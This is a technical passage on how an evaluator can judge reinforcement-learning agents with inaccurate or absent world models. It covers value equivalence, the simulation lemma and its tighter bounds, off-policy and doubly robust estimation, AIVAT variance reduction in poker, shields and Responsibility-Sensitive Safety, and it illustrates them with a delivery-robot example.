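The study covers one program and three deterministic environments, and He and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to systems with additional training objectives. There is some evidence that training on a wider set of policies helps. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues stored MuZero's past policies and trained the model on their values as well. This gave a small but significant improvement in median score on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. That score measures how well the agent played, not how accurately the model would judge an unfamiliar policy.

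### The right average with the wrong risk

An evaluator needs to know in advance both the policies it will judge and the criterion it will use to judge them. The model with a permanent queue has the right average time for the bridge but leaves out the risk of an hour-long trip, so it is no use to an operator who cares about late parcels.

Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this weakness is general. Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. Always choosing a gives a return of 0, while always choosing b gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2. A proper value-equivalent model can replace that spread with a certain 0, since the average is the same. Someone who dislikes risk should choose a, but in the model both actions give the same return.

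Kastner and colleagues show that proper value equivalence guarantees the best policy only for criteria that depend solely on the average return. Matching the whole distribution of returns would work for every criterion, but they consider it intractable to learn in general. Their practical version instead matches selected statistics of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, so the evaluator must again decide beforehand which kinds of risk to consider.

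A change in the reward causes a similar problem. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal. The optimal value of a position is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. Two positions at the same distance have the same value, so a model can send the agent to the wrong one without changing the values. An evaluator could use that model to judge whether the agent takes the shortest route, but not whether it enters a room it should avoid.

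*VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning towards goals from previously collected data, is designed to use this freedom. Its model only has to predict a state with the right value for the goal, even if that isn't the state that actually follows. The method also keeps the policy close to the data, so the policy avoids the unfamiliar actions that caused problems for MuZero's model.

Adding more policies does not generally remove the ambiguity. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for some environments with four or more states, knowing the value of every policy at every discount factor under a single reward does not determine the transition probabilities. Values under a sufficiently varied set of rewards do determine them. A model fitted to delivery times may therefore be unreliable about the pupils waiting at the crossing, however many robots contributed data.

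### Training can favour the wrong model

The discussion so far assumes that the evaluator's model meets its conditions exactly. A learned model meets them only approximately, and some training methods introduce a systematic error. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies value-aware model learning, the family of methods, including MuZero's, that train a model by how well it predicts values.

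These methods commonly draw a next state from the model and penalise the squared difference between its value and the value of the state that really occurred. Suppose the bridge is open 75% of the time, and the model allows for only two situations, open and closed. If the model has the correct 75%, its draws differ from the real outcome 37.5% of the time, because each draw is independent of what really happens. If the bridge is always open in the model, the rate falls to 25%. Every mismatch gets the same penalty, so training favours the model that is always open. An evaluator using it would expect the bridge route to take 10 minutes and recommend it over the 20-minute road, although the bridge route really takes 22.5 minutes on average.

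The penalty includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so it favors models that are too certain. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it. On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected method reliably had the lowest error in predicted values, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated control tasks, correcting a MuZero-style method clearly improved the performance of humanoids but made less difference for dogs.

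MuZero avoids this particular error because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right average value one step ahead even in a random environment. The permanent queue is one such model. It replaces varying outcomes with a single fixed one that gives the right average, so it is useless for judging risk.

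There is also evidence that predicting future states can help a model learn more accurate values, even if those states are irrelevant to the final verdict. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a study of robot control, compared a model that predicts only value with one that predicts both value and future states. The value-only model was faster, taking 0.11 seconds per prediction versus 0.25, but its average error was higher (0.084 versus 0.062). Its rankings were also less accurate, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.73 versus 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

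### Deciding in advance what to judge

Value-equivalent models are easiest to justify when the evaluator has a fixed list of policies and a fixed criterion. For example, an operator who compares the same two routes by average time every month can use a very crude model without any loss. These models are hardest to justify when new agents keep arriving or when the evaluator is looking for harms that nobody has listed yet.

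Lengthening the list of functions a model must match can make the model less useful. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, replace exact equality with a tolerated error, which lets them bound the loss from planning with an imperfect model. In their experiments, agents with little capacity sometimes did better with a model that was accurate for a few functions than with one that was less accurate for many. Likewise, an evaluator that tries to prepare for every question may answer the important ones badly.

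*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) points out that research on value equivalence mostly explains how to train a model, and offers no measure for comparing models that others have trained by different methods. It proposes measuring prediction error where it affects decisions, but someone who receives a finished model would again need to know which decisions those are.

Yu and colleagues propose that developers write a "decision contract" declaring the policies, values and outcomes for which a model is meant to be accurate. For the delivery robot, the contract might cover the average time of policies that choose between the bridge and the road. An evaluator who read it would know not to use the model for the ferry, late parcels or the pupils at the crossing.

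## How much can an inaccurate model distort a verdict?

Even when an evaluator knows exactly which policies and outcomes to judge, it has only inexact estimates of facts such as how often a bridge closes. The simulation lemma is the basic result on how much such errors matter. It uses the largest error in a model's predictions for a single step to set an upper limit on the error in the values calculated from those predictions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002.

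### The simulation lemma

Suppose the model has the same states and actions as the true environment. Let e_r be its largest error in the reward for any state and action. Let e_p be its largest total error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the bridge is open with probability 0.9 and the model has 0.895, the model is off by 0.005 for both the open and the closed bridge, so e_p is 0.01.

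Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ). Now take one policy, and let D be the largest gap in any state between its value in the environment and its value in the model. Both values consist of the reward for the next action plus γ times the average value of the state that follows, so the gap in a given state can come from three places:

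- The reward may be wrong, which adds at most e_r.
- The model may average over the next states with the wrong probabilities. Misplaced probability counts twice in e_p, once where it is missing and once where there is too much, so at most e_p/2 is in the wrong place. The values of two states differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ), so this adds at most γ·e_p·R_max/(2(1 − γ)).
- The model's values for the next states may be wrong too, which adds at most γD.

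This is true in every state, including the one with the largest gap, so

D ≤ e_r + γ·e_p·R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma, in the form in which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it:

D ≤ e_r/(1 − γ) + γ·e_p·R_max/(2(1 − γ)²).

With exact rewards, R_max = 1 and e_p = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 at γ = 0.9, where the maximum possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 49.5 and the maximum is 100, so the same error could throw the estimated value off by almost half the maximum.

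This is because the bound for transition errors includes the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. At γ = 0.99, there are about 100 steps where the model can predict the wrong next state, and each wrong prediction can affect the 100 or so steps after it. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, so e_r = 0.01 adds an error of at most 1 out of a possible 100.

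### How bad the worst case really is

Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the lemma overstates the worst case. The lemma's proof allows e_p/2 of the probability to be misplaced at every step, without accounting for what was already misplaced. Over a long run, the misplaced probability can add up to more than 1. With e_p = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the lemma gives a bound of 148.5, although no error can exceed 100.

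Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the environment still place on the same states. This overlap starts at 1 and keeps at least a fraction 1 − e_p/2 of its size at each step. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_r)/(1 − γ(1 − e_p/2)).

With exact rewards and e_p = 0.01, this bound is 0.43 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9 and 33.1 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. It is only slightly lower than the lemma's bound at the shorter horizon (γ = 0.9) but a third lower at the longer one.

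This bound is the tightest possible using only e_r and e_p, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but in the evaluator's model it has a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 100 but its value in the model is 66.9, so the evaluator undervalues it by a third even though the model is almost right about every step.

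### Measuring the error in value

The machine is such a bad case because a breakdown costs everything that would have followed. If the model confused two states of nearly equal value 0.5% of the time, it would hardly matter. An evaluator can therefore measure the model's error in the average value of the next state, with the model's own values for those states. If this error is at most e_v everywhere and the rewards are exact, then D ≤ γ·e_v + γD, and so

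D ≤ γ·e_v/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 and e_v = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 out of 100, compared with 49.5 from the lemma.

The two figures are not quite comparable. When values range from 0 to 100, misplacing 0.5% of the probability can change the next state's average value by 0.5, so e_v = 0.01 is fifty times stricter about errors that affect value. It places no limit on other errors. The model with a permanent queue at the bridge has e_p = 2, the largest error possible, but e_v = 0 for delivery time. A model is value equivalent when its one-step error is zero for every policy and function on the evaluator's list.

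Small errors in value can still accumulate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that if an estimate of a policy's value is inconsistent by at most C from one step to the next, it can be wrong by as much as C/(1 − γ). The error is largest when the inconsistencies all have the same sign and size, so none cancel. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that better guarantees have to come from changing what a model learns to predict, because a tighter analysis would add little.

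### When a verdict is safe

Let B be the model's largest error in the value of any option the evaluator compares. How much B matters depends on the verdict. To be sure that an option meets a fixed standard, the evaluator needs its estimated value to be at least B above that standard. To be sure which of two options is better, it needs their estimated values to differ by more than 2B, because one estimate may be B too high and the other B too low. A numerical regret score can also be off by up to 2B.

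Suppose an evaluator estimates 15 minutes for the bridge and 20 for the road. If each estimate is off by at most 2 minutes, the bridge takes no more than 17 minutes and the road no less than 18, so the ranking is safe. If each could be off by 3 minutes, the bridge might take 18 and the road 17, and the ranking might be wrong. The evaluator can still accept the bridge route, because even 18 minutes meets the operator's standard of 18.

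An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose 2B for the same reason. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most the model's error about the best policy plus its error about the chosen policy. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the loss equals this bound. Two actions have true rewards of 2 and 0, and the model assigns both a reward of 1. The model is off by 1 for each action, but an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2.

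For a long task with γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, the margins an evaluator needs are as follows.

| What the evaluator knows about the model | Largest error in value (out of 100) | Estimated margin needed to rank safely |
|---|---|---|
| e_p = 0.01, by the simulation lemma | 49.5 | 99 |
| e_p = 0.01, by Lobel and Parr's bound | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| e_v = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

By the lemma alone, the evaluator could hardly ever rank anything.

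Zhu and colleagues turn the margin rule into a procedure. An agent starts with a reference action, and a model predicts that another action would do better. The agent switches only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error plus the uncertainty in the estimate. Otherwise, it keeps the reference action while it gathers more evidence. Over 11,520 decisions in small simulated worlds, this procedure cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

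Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many observations. If p is really 0.9, an evaluator needs about 25 mornings of observation to estimate it to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, which is enough to rank the routes. Estimating it to within 0.005, which corresponds to e_p = 0.01, would take about 9,700 mornings, or 27 years.

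An evaluator's mistake does little harm when the options are nearly equal. If p is 0.801 and the evaluator estimates 0.799, it ranks the routes incorrectly, but the robot loses only three seconds a trip by following its advice.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Similar bounds apply to an evaluator that merges states. Abel and colleagues consider merging states when the value of every action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, differs by at most e between them. They prove that an agent that follows the best policy in the merged model loses at most

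2e/(1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps. Merging changes the value of an action by at most e/(1 − γ). By the same doubling as before, the best action in the merged model is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) worse than the truly best action. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once e reaches (1 − γ)/2, because the loss it allows is then at least as large as the highest possible value. At γ = 0.95, this happens at e = 0.025. The bound is weaker still if the evaluator merges states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, because it then has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator and grows with the number of states.

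In Abel and colleagues' experiments, losses were often much smaller than the bound allows. In one, an agent drives a taxi around a grid to deliver passengers, with γ = 0.95. For e between 0.02 and 0.025, the merged model had fewer states and the resulting policy lost nothing, although the bound permits a loss of 16 to 20 out of a possible 20. Performance dropped sharply when states were merged more aggressively. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since an agent that confuses states it needs to distinguish never reaches the goal and earns nothing. In a random environment with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

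### What worst-case bounds leave out

The simulation lemma uses the largest error in any state, including states the agent never visits. The bound in *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) instead weights each error in the simulation by how often the agent would reach that situation in the real world. Memphis is a simulated test in which an AI agent directs two workers in Cairo who build desk lamps. A mistake about a shop that the agent never contacts does not affect its expected score.

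Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the individual errors, so their bound gives no numerical guarantee. Estimating those errors would take a lot of data. In the real attempt they based the simulation on, technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, which gives a 90% interval of 0.27 to 0.85 for the true rate. Narrowing that to ±0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 such attempts.

Ignoring unvisited states is riskier when the evaluator wants to measure regret, because the best alternative may involve one of those states, as with the ferry the robot never used.

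Some errors cancel when an evaluator compares two policies, such as wrongly adding five minutes of loading time to every trip. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive an exact formula. The error in a policy's value is 1/(1 − γ) times the model's average one-step error over the situations the policy visits in the real environment. The error in the margin between two policies is the difference between their value errors, so any error they share cancels.

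One test compared true returns with a model's predicted returns for 45 policies controlling a simulated running cheetah and 45 controlling a simulated walker. For the walker, the true returns ranged from 24 to 171 and the predicted returns only from 25 to 137, but the two rankings of the policies still had a Kendall coefficient of 0.80. The coefficient for the cheetah was 0.96. Among walker policies from the same training run, the error in the margin between two policies was only 11% of what it would have been if their separate errors had added up. The figure for the cheetah was 67%, so an evaluator cannot count on errors cancelling to the same degree everywhere. Cancellation is particularly doubtful for an agent that has trained against the evaluator's model.

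Adding candidates can also lead to a worse choice, because the policy that looks best may rank first only because of an error in its favour. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidate walker policies from 8 to 32, the average regret of the policy the model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale. For the cheetah, it fell from 0.001 to 0.0001.

The lemma also treats every wrong prediction of the next state as if it could cause the largest possible error. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a model can predict the wrong state and still predict a reasonable reward, and derives a tighter bound that takes this into account.

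An evaluator that waits for a guarantee will often return no verdict, even when the model's ranking is correct. Ariq and Ahmad used real trials to correct the model's estimates and eliminated a policy only when they could guarantee that another was better. Their error intervals contained the true margin more than 99.7% of the time. But with eight real trials per comparison, the method could certify a winner in only 13.2% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker.

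### More accurate models can give worse verdicts

The direction of an error can matter more than its size. The two options from Yang and colleagues are worth 80 and 100. Estimating the better one at 200 preserves the ranking, while estimating it at 70 reverses the ranking. Overestimating the better option never changes the ranking, but it does distort the calculated regret. If an agent picks the option worth 80, its true regret is 20, but an evaluator would calculate 120 with the estimate of 200 and zero with the estimate of 70.

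Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in learned models. Developers usually train a model to predict the next state, then use it to choose actions that earn rewards. The paper calls the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. It compared 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a running cheetah, measuring the probability each model assigned to the transitions that really occurred (its likelihood) and the reward a planning program earned with it. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour tended to earn more, but likelihood on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

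Lambert and colleagues also took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They found a version with slightly higher likelihood that earned only 98. The changes affected only the last layer, which holds about 1% of the model's parameters. Because they searched for this model deliberately, it proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common. The comparison of 3,400 ordinary models is better evidence of how weak the relationship between likelihood and reward can be in practice.

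These experiments measured how well planners performed, but they are relevant to evaluators because both must rank actions by their predicted results. An evaluator therefore can't establish that its verdicts are right just by checking how often its model predicts the next state correctly.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to transitions near the best known route through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but performance suffered when the data stayed too close to that route, because the model then had too little data on what happens after a small deviation. This is a serious gap for an evaluator, which is meant to judge deviations from good behaviour.

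A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), calls the relationship highly nuanced. Some studies find that extra accuracy brings diminishing returns, while in one theoretical framework, learning from single transitions is optimal. Yu and colleagues argue that the problem has returned with video-generation models because researchers often score them on visual quality. A convincing video of a robot crossing a bridge is not evidence that the model has the right value of p.

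### An accurate model can still mislead an agent

The models discussed so far belong to the evaluator, but many agents also use their own. Zhu and colleagues showed in September 2026 that checking the accuracy of an agent's model is not, in general, enough to justify approving the agent, even if the model gives almost exactly the right value for every possible policy.

In one example, an agent chooses among three actions with true rewards of 0, 0 and, say, 10. Its model is correct except that it gives the first action a reward of 0.001. The agent takes the second action if its model gives the first a positive reward, and otherwise takes the third. It would earn 10 with the true rewards but earns nothing with the slightly wrong model. Making the error smaller does not help, because any positive reward for the first action leads to the same choice. If the two branches of the rule were swapped,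 the wrong model would help the agent instead.

This is consistent with the margin rule, which limits the loss only for an agent that takes the best action according to its model. This agent does not, since the third action is worth 10 in its model too. An evaluator with the same slightly wrong model could see that the agent's choice is bad, and would calculate the regret correctly. But it could not infer from the model's accuracy that the agent will choose well.

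The rule is artificial, but software can contain similar triggers. A delivery robot might stop and wait for help whenever its map shows a toll, however small. Zhu and colleagues note that assuming the agent responds smoothly to changes in its model would rule out the example. That assumption is hard to check for a black-box agent, whose workings the evaluator cannot inspect, so it is safer to evaluate the policies the agent produces.

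Establishing why an agent failed is harder still. Zhu and colleagues divide the agent's loss into a part caused by its decision rule, which would remain even with a perfect model, and a part caused by errors in its model. They prove that an evaluator who knows both the rule and the model may still be unable to separate the two parts, however long they watch the agent. The missing information can concern actions the agent never tries. In 400 pairs of simulated cases, the agent's record was identical for both cases in each pair, so evaluators limited to that record could only guess and were right 50.25% of the time. Testing the untried actions raised this to 100%.

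## Can an evaluator reach sound verdicts with a wrong model, or with none?

An evaluator that cannot make its model accurate can still use a method that does not require accuracy. It can judge from records of what happened and use a model only to reduce the effect of luck, or it can use a model whose errors only make the verdict more cautious.

### Averaging outcomes

The simplest way to judge a policy without a model is to run it many times and average the returns. The evaluator need not know why bridges close, or even that a bridge exists. The average is unbiased, meaning it has no systematic tendency to be too high or too low.

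The drawback is the number of trials needed. The delivery robot's bridge trips take 10 minutes or 60, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. After 25 trips, the average is still typically off by about 3 minutes, and halving that error takes 100 trips. Poker needs even more trials. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet), which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

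Averaging also requires someone to run the policy, which may be the very thing the evaluator is supposed to approve first.

### Reusing another agent's records

Suppose the depot's old robot chose its route every morning by flipping a coin, and the operator wants to know how a new robot that always takes the bridge would do. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the basic method is importance sampling. The evaluator multiplies each recorded result by a weight, which is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's.

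Each bridge trip gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each road trip gets 0. Suppose that in 20 mornings the old robot took each route ten times, and the bridge was closed on one of the bridge trips. That trip took 60 minutes and the other nine took 10 minutes each, so the weighted total is 2 × (9 × 10 + 60) = 300 minutes. Dividing by 20 mornings gives 15 minutes, the right average for the bridge.

This calculation uses no environment model, but the evaluator has to know how likely the old robot was to choose each route. The old robot must also have had some chance of making every choice the new one would make. If it never took the ferry, its records contain no ferry trips to reweight. If it looked at the bridge before choosing without the evaluator knowing, its bridge trips would be unusually fast and the estimate would be too low.

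Over several steps, the weights multiply. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, about one record in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 matches a given fixed plan. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other record gets zero. Suppose the plan always earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the evaluator has 10,000 records. About 99% of the time, no record matches and the estimate is 0. Otherwise, usually one record matches and the estimate is about 105. The method is unbiased, but in this example it never gives an estimate close to the true value of 1.

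Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. One common improvement weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, so one record in eight is usable for a reward at step 3. Another divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which limits extreme estimates but adds some bias. Neither helps much if nobody has followed anything like the plan. The problem is smaller when the policies are similar. If the old policy made the planned choice 95% of the time at each step, more than a third of its records would match the whole plan.

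### Correcting a model with records

An evaluator with both a model and a set of records can combine them. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate from each record is

V̂(s) + ρ(r − R̂(s, a)).

Here V̂(s) is the new policy's value in the model, ρ is the importance weight, r is the recorded result, and R̂(s, a) is the result the model predicts for the recorded action. The evaluator averages this expression over all records.

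Suppose the evaluator's model puts the bridge route at 25 minutes when it really takes 15. On the old robot's bridge trips, the recorded times average 10 minutes less than predicted. Those trips are half of the records and each have a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−10) = −10 minutes. The estimate is therefore 25 − 10 = 15 minutes, which is correct.

The evaluator might also be wrong about the old robot. If it thinks the robot chose the bridge 80% of the time, when it actually chose it 50% of the time, it gives each bridge trip a weight of 1.25. This gives the following average estimates, in minutes.

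| Bridge time in the model | Assumed share of bridge trips | Model alone | Importance sampling alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (right) | 50% (right) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 (wrong) | 50% (right) | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 (right) | 80% (wrong) | 15 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 25 (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 25 | 9.4 | 18.75 |

If the model is correct, the differences between recorded and predicted times average zero, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights. If the weights are correct, the correction equals the model's error and cancels it. If both are wrong, the remaining error is the model's error multiplied by the weights' error. Here the model is off by 10 minutes and the weights correct only 62.5% of that, leaving an error of 3.75 minutes.

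An evaluator that wrote the old robot's software may know the action probabilities exactly, and the estimate is then unbiased however wrong the model is. If the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities, Jiang and Li say, the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the amount of data grows. The model must also be fitted to different data from the records used to correct it, because a model that had memorised those records would match them perfectly, and its mistakes would not show up as differences. Jiang and Li therefore split the data in half, fit a model to each half, correct it with the other half, and average the two results.

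A bad model still makes the estimate less precise. For the coin-flipping robot, importance sampling has a standard deviation of 26 minutes per record. The doubly robust estimator has a standard deviation of 21 minutes with the correct model, 23 with the model that is off by 10 minutes, and 50 with an absurd model in which the bridge route takes 60 minutes. More records can overcome this imprecision, but they don't correct the bias of a biased model used alone.

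For longer tasks, the evaluator applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end. Jiang and Li tested this on a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, using 5,000 records of random driving. For all four policies they evaluated, the doubly robust method with a suitable split of the data was more accurate than importance sampling that used all the data.

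Even this method can't reliably evaluate the 20-step plan if the environment is random. Jiang and Li prove that, without assumptions about the environment's structure, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with a perfect value function. That minimum variance still includes the squared weights, so any randomness in the plan's final outcome counts 1,048,576 times in the variance of a single record's estimate. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids multiplying weights over steps by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. Its estimate is accurate if either the comparison or the value function is accurate, but the evaluator now has to learn the comparison from data.

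### Taking the luck out of poker

If an evaluator knows the odds of a chance event, it can subtract the luck from each result. Suppose it knows that the bridge is closed one morning in ten, and guesses that a closure adds 40 minutes to the trip, when it really adds 50. By that guess, closures add 4 minutes on average. When the bridge is open, the evaluator treats the robot as 4 minutes luckier than average and counts the 10-minute trip as 14 minutes. When the bridge is closed, it treats the robot as 36 minutes unluckier than average and counts the 60-minute trip as 24 minutes.

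These adjusted times still average 15 minutes, but their standard deviation is 3 instead of 15. With the correct guess of 50, every adjusted time would be exactly 15. Even a guess that closures save 10 minutes leaves the average at 15, although it makes the times more variable. An error in the odds is worse because it shifts the average. An evaluator that thinks the bridge is closed one morning in five would get an average of 19 minutes.

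AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, applies this idea to poker and requires a value function, which estimates how good each position is for a player. For every card dealt, it subtracts the difference between the value after that card and the average over all the cards that could have come. It does the same for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, since good poker players randomise. It also averages over the other private cards that player could have held, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way.

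Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT's corrections average zero for any value function fixed in advance, so the result is unbiased even if the value function is poor. A player therefore cannot look better by adapting to the method. The evaluator still has to know the rules, the odds of every card and the strategy of at least one player. If the evaluator knows only the card odds, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT, an older and less precise method.

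In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, a reduction of about 68%. An evaluator would need less than a tenth as many hands for the same precision. AIVAT achieved this with a value function that came from a much simplified version of the game and could not distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny game, an almost perfect value function gave a reduction of 99.8%. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% when one player called or raised at random, because the value function assumed sensible play. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a reduction larger than the 68% above when researchers used AIVAT to evaluate the poker program DeepStack.

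The AIVAT correction can reverse the impression given by raw results. Pluribus, a program that played against five professionals at a time, finished its experiment with a loss. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the corrected results showed superhuman play.

Kim and Sandholm also found a way to abuse the method. They chose a value function after seeing the Pluribus data, tuning it to make the results look as consistent as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. This is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss, and even a tenth of a big blind per hand counts as immense. By tuning the function differently, they could make Pluribus look certain to win or certain to lose. An evaluator must therefore fix its value function before it sees the results. Giving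 less weight to uncertain estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to a further 43%, but it can introduce bias.

### Models that err towards caution

Records of past decisions are a poor guide to rare disasters. A disaster that has never happened in 10,000 trips may still happen in the next 10,000. To rule out a disaster, an evaluator can instead use a conservative model, which includes every outcome that can happen and perhaps some that cannot.

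Suppose the robot carries medicine that spoils after 90 minutes. Only passing ships close the bridge, and a trip with a closure takes 60 minutes. Icy roads can add up to 15 minutes. The evaluator's model allows any combination of ships and ice but assigns no probabilities, so a bridge trip can take anywhere from 10 to 75 minutes. Every real trip is also possible in the model, so the medicine will always arrive before it spoils, and the evaluator can approve the bridge without knowing p.

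The argument works in only one direction. If the medicine spoils after 70 minutes, the model contains a trip that ruins it, but that trip may not exist in reality. Here it doesn't, because ships do not sail on icy mornings, so the evaluator has raised a false alarm.

The trip that caused the alarm shows what the model is missing. It combines a passing ship with an icy road, so the evaluator should separate icy mornings from ice-free ones. The longest trip is then 25 minutes on an icy morning and 60 on any other, and the evaluator can prove that the medicine survives. If the limit were 50 minutes, the refined model would still contain a trip that is too long, on an ice-free morning with a passing ship. That trip can really happen, so the evaluator should reject the bridge route.

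In what computer scientists call counterexample-guided refinement, the evaluator starts with a coarse model, looks for a violation, and checks whether it could really occur. If it couldn't, the evaluator adds the detail that rules it out and tries again. This partly solves the problem of finding the relevant features without modelling everything first, because the evaluator adds only details that affect a proof. The procedure works only if somebody can tell a real violation from a spurious one.

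A worst-case model is a poor basis for ranking or scoring decisions. The bridge is faster than the road on average, but its worst trip takes 60 minutes and the road's takes 20, so a worst-case model would rank the road first. An evaluator also can't calculate regret from such a model, because regret here depends on average times, which the model doesn't include.

### Shields

An evaluator can also apply a conservative model while the agent is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an action if and only if it is unsafe. Because the shield checks actions only for safety, its model needs to cover only the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

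An action can be unsafe without causing immediate harm. A robot heading for a river too fast to stop, for example, is not yet in the water but can no longer avoid it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore defines a state as safe if the agent has some strategy that avoids harm forever, whatever the environment does. Its shield allows only actions that keep the agent in such states.

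*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the shield once, before the agent starts learning. In one test an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, and in another it avoids an opponent, with a shield built for the worst moves that opponent could make. The tool generates the model automatically from the program that simulates the world. This avoids most of the difficulty of modeling a real river or street, for which no such program exists.

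### How far behind should a car stay?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a conservative model for real streets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to standardise the requirements for every self-driving car. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS breaks safety down into checkable conditions, and that a mathematical theorem guarantees no collisions if those conditions are obeyed.

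The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car may brake as hard as b_max at any moment. The rear car needs a response time t, during which it may still be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the safe distance is

d = v_r·t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is how far it travels while braking, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s². Then

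d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

An evaluator who applies this rule does not have to predict whether the front driver will brake, or why. If the rear car kept its speed steady before braking and then also braked at 8 m/s², 10 metres would be enough. The rule requires the other 30 metres because it assumes the worst case, and on most days they are not needed.

The guarantee still holds only if the assumed numbers are right. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs a gap of 59 metres. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the rear car needs 65 metres. Both cases fall outside the model, so the proof for 40 metres does not apply.

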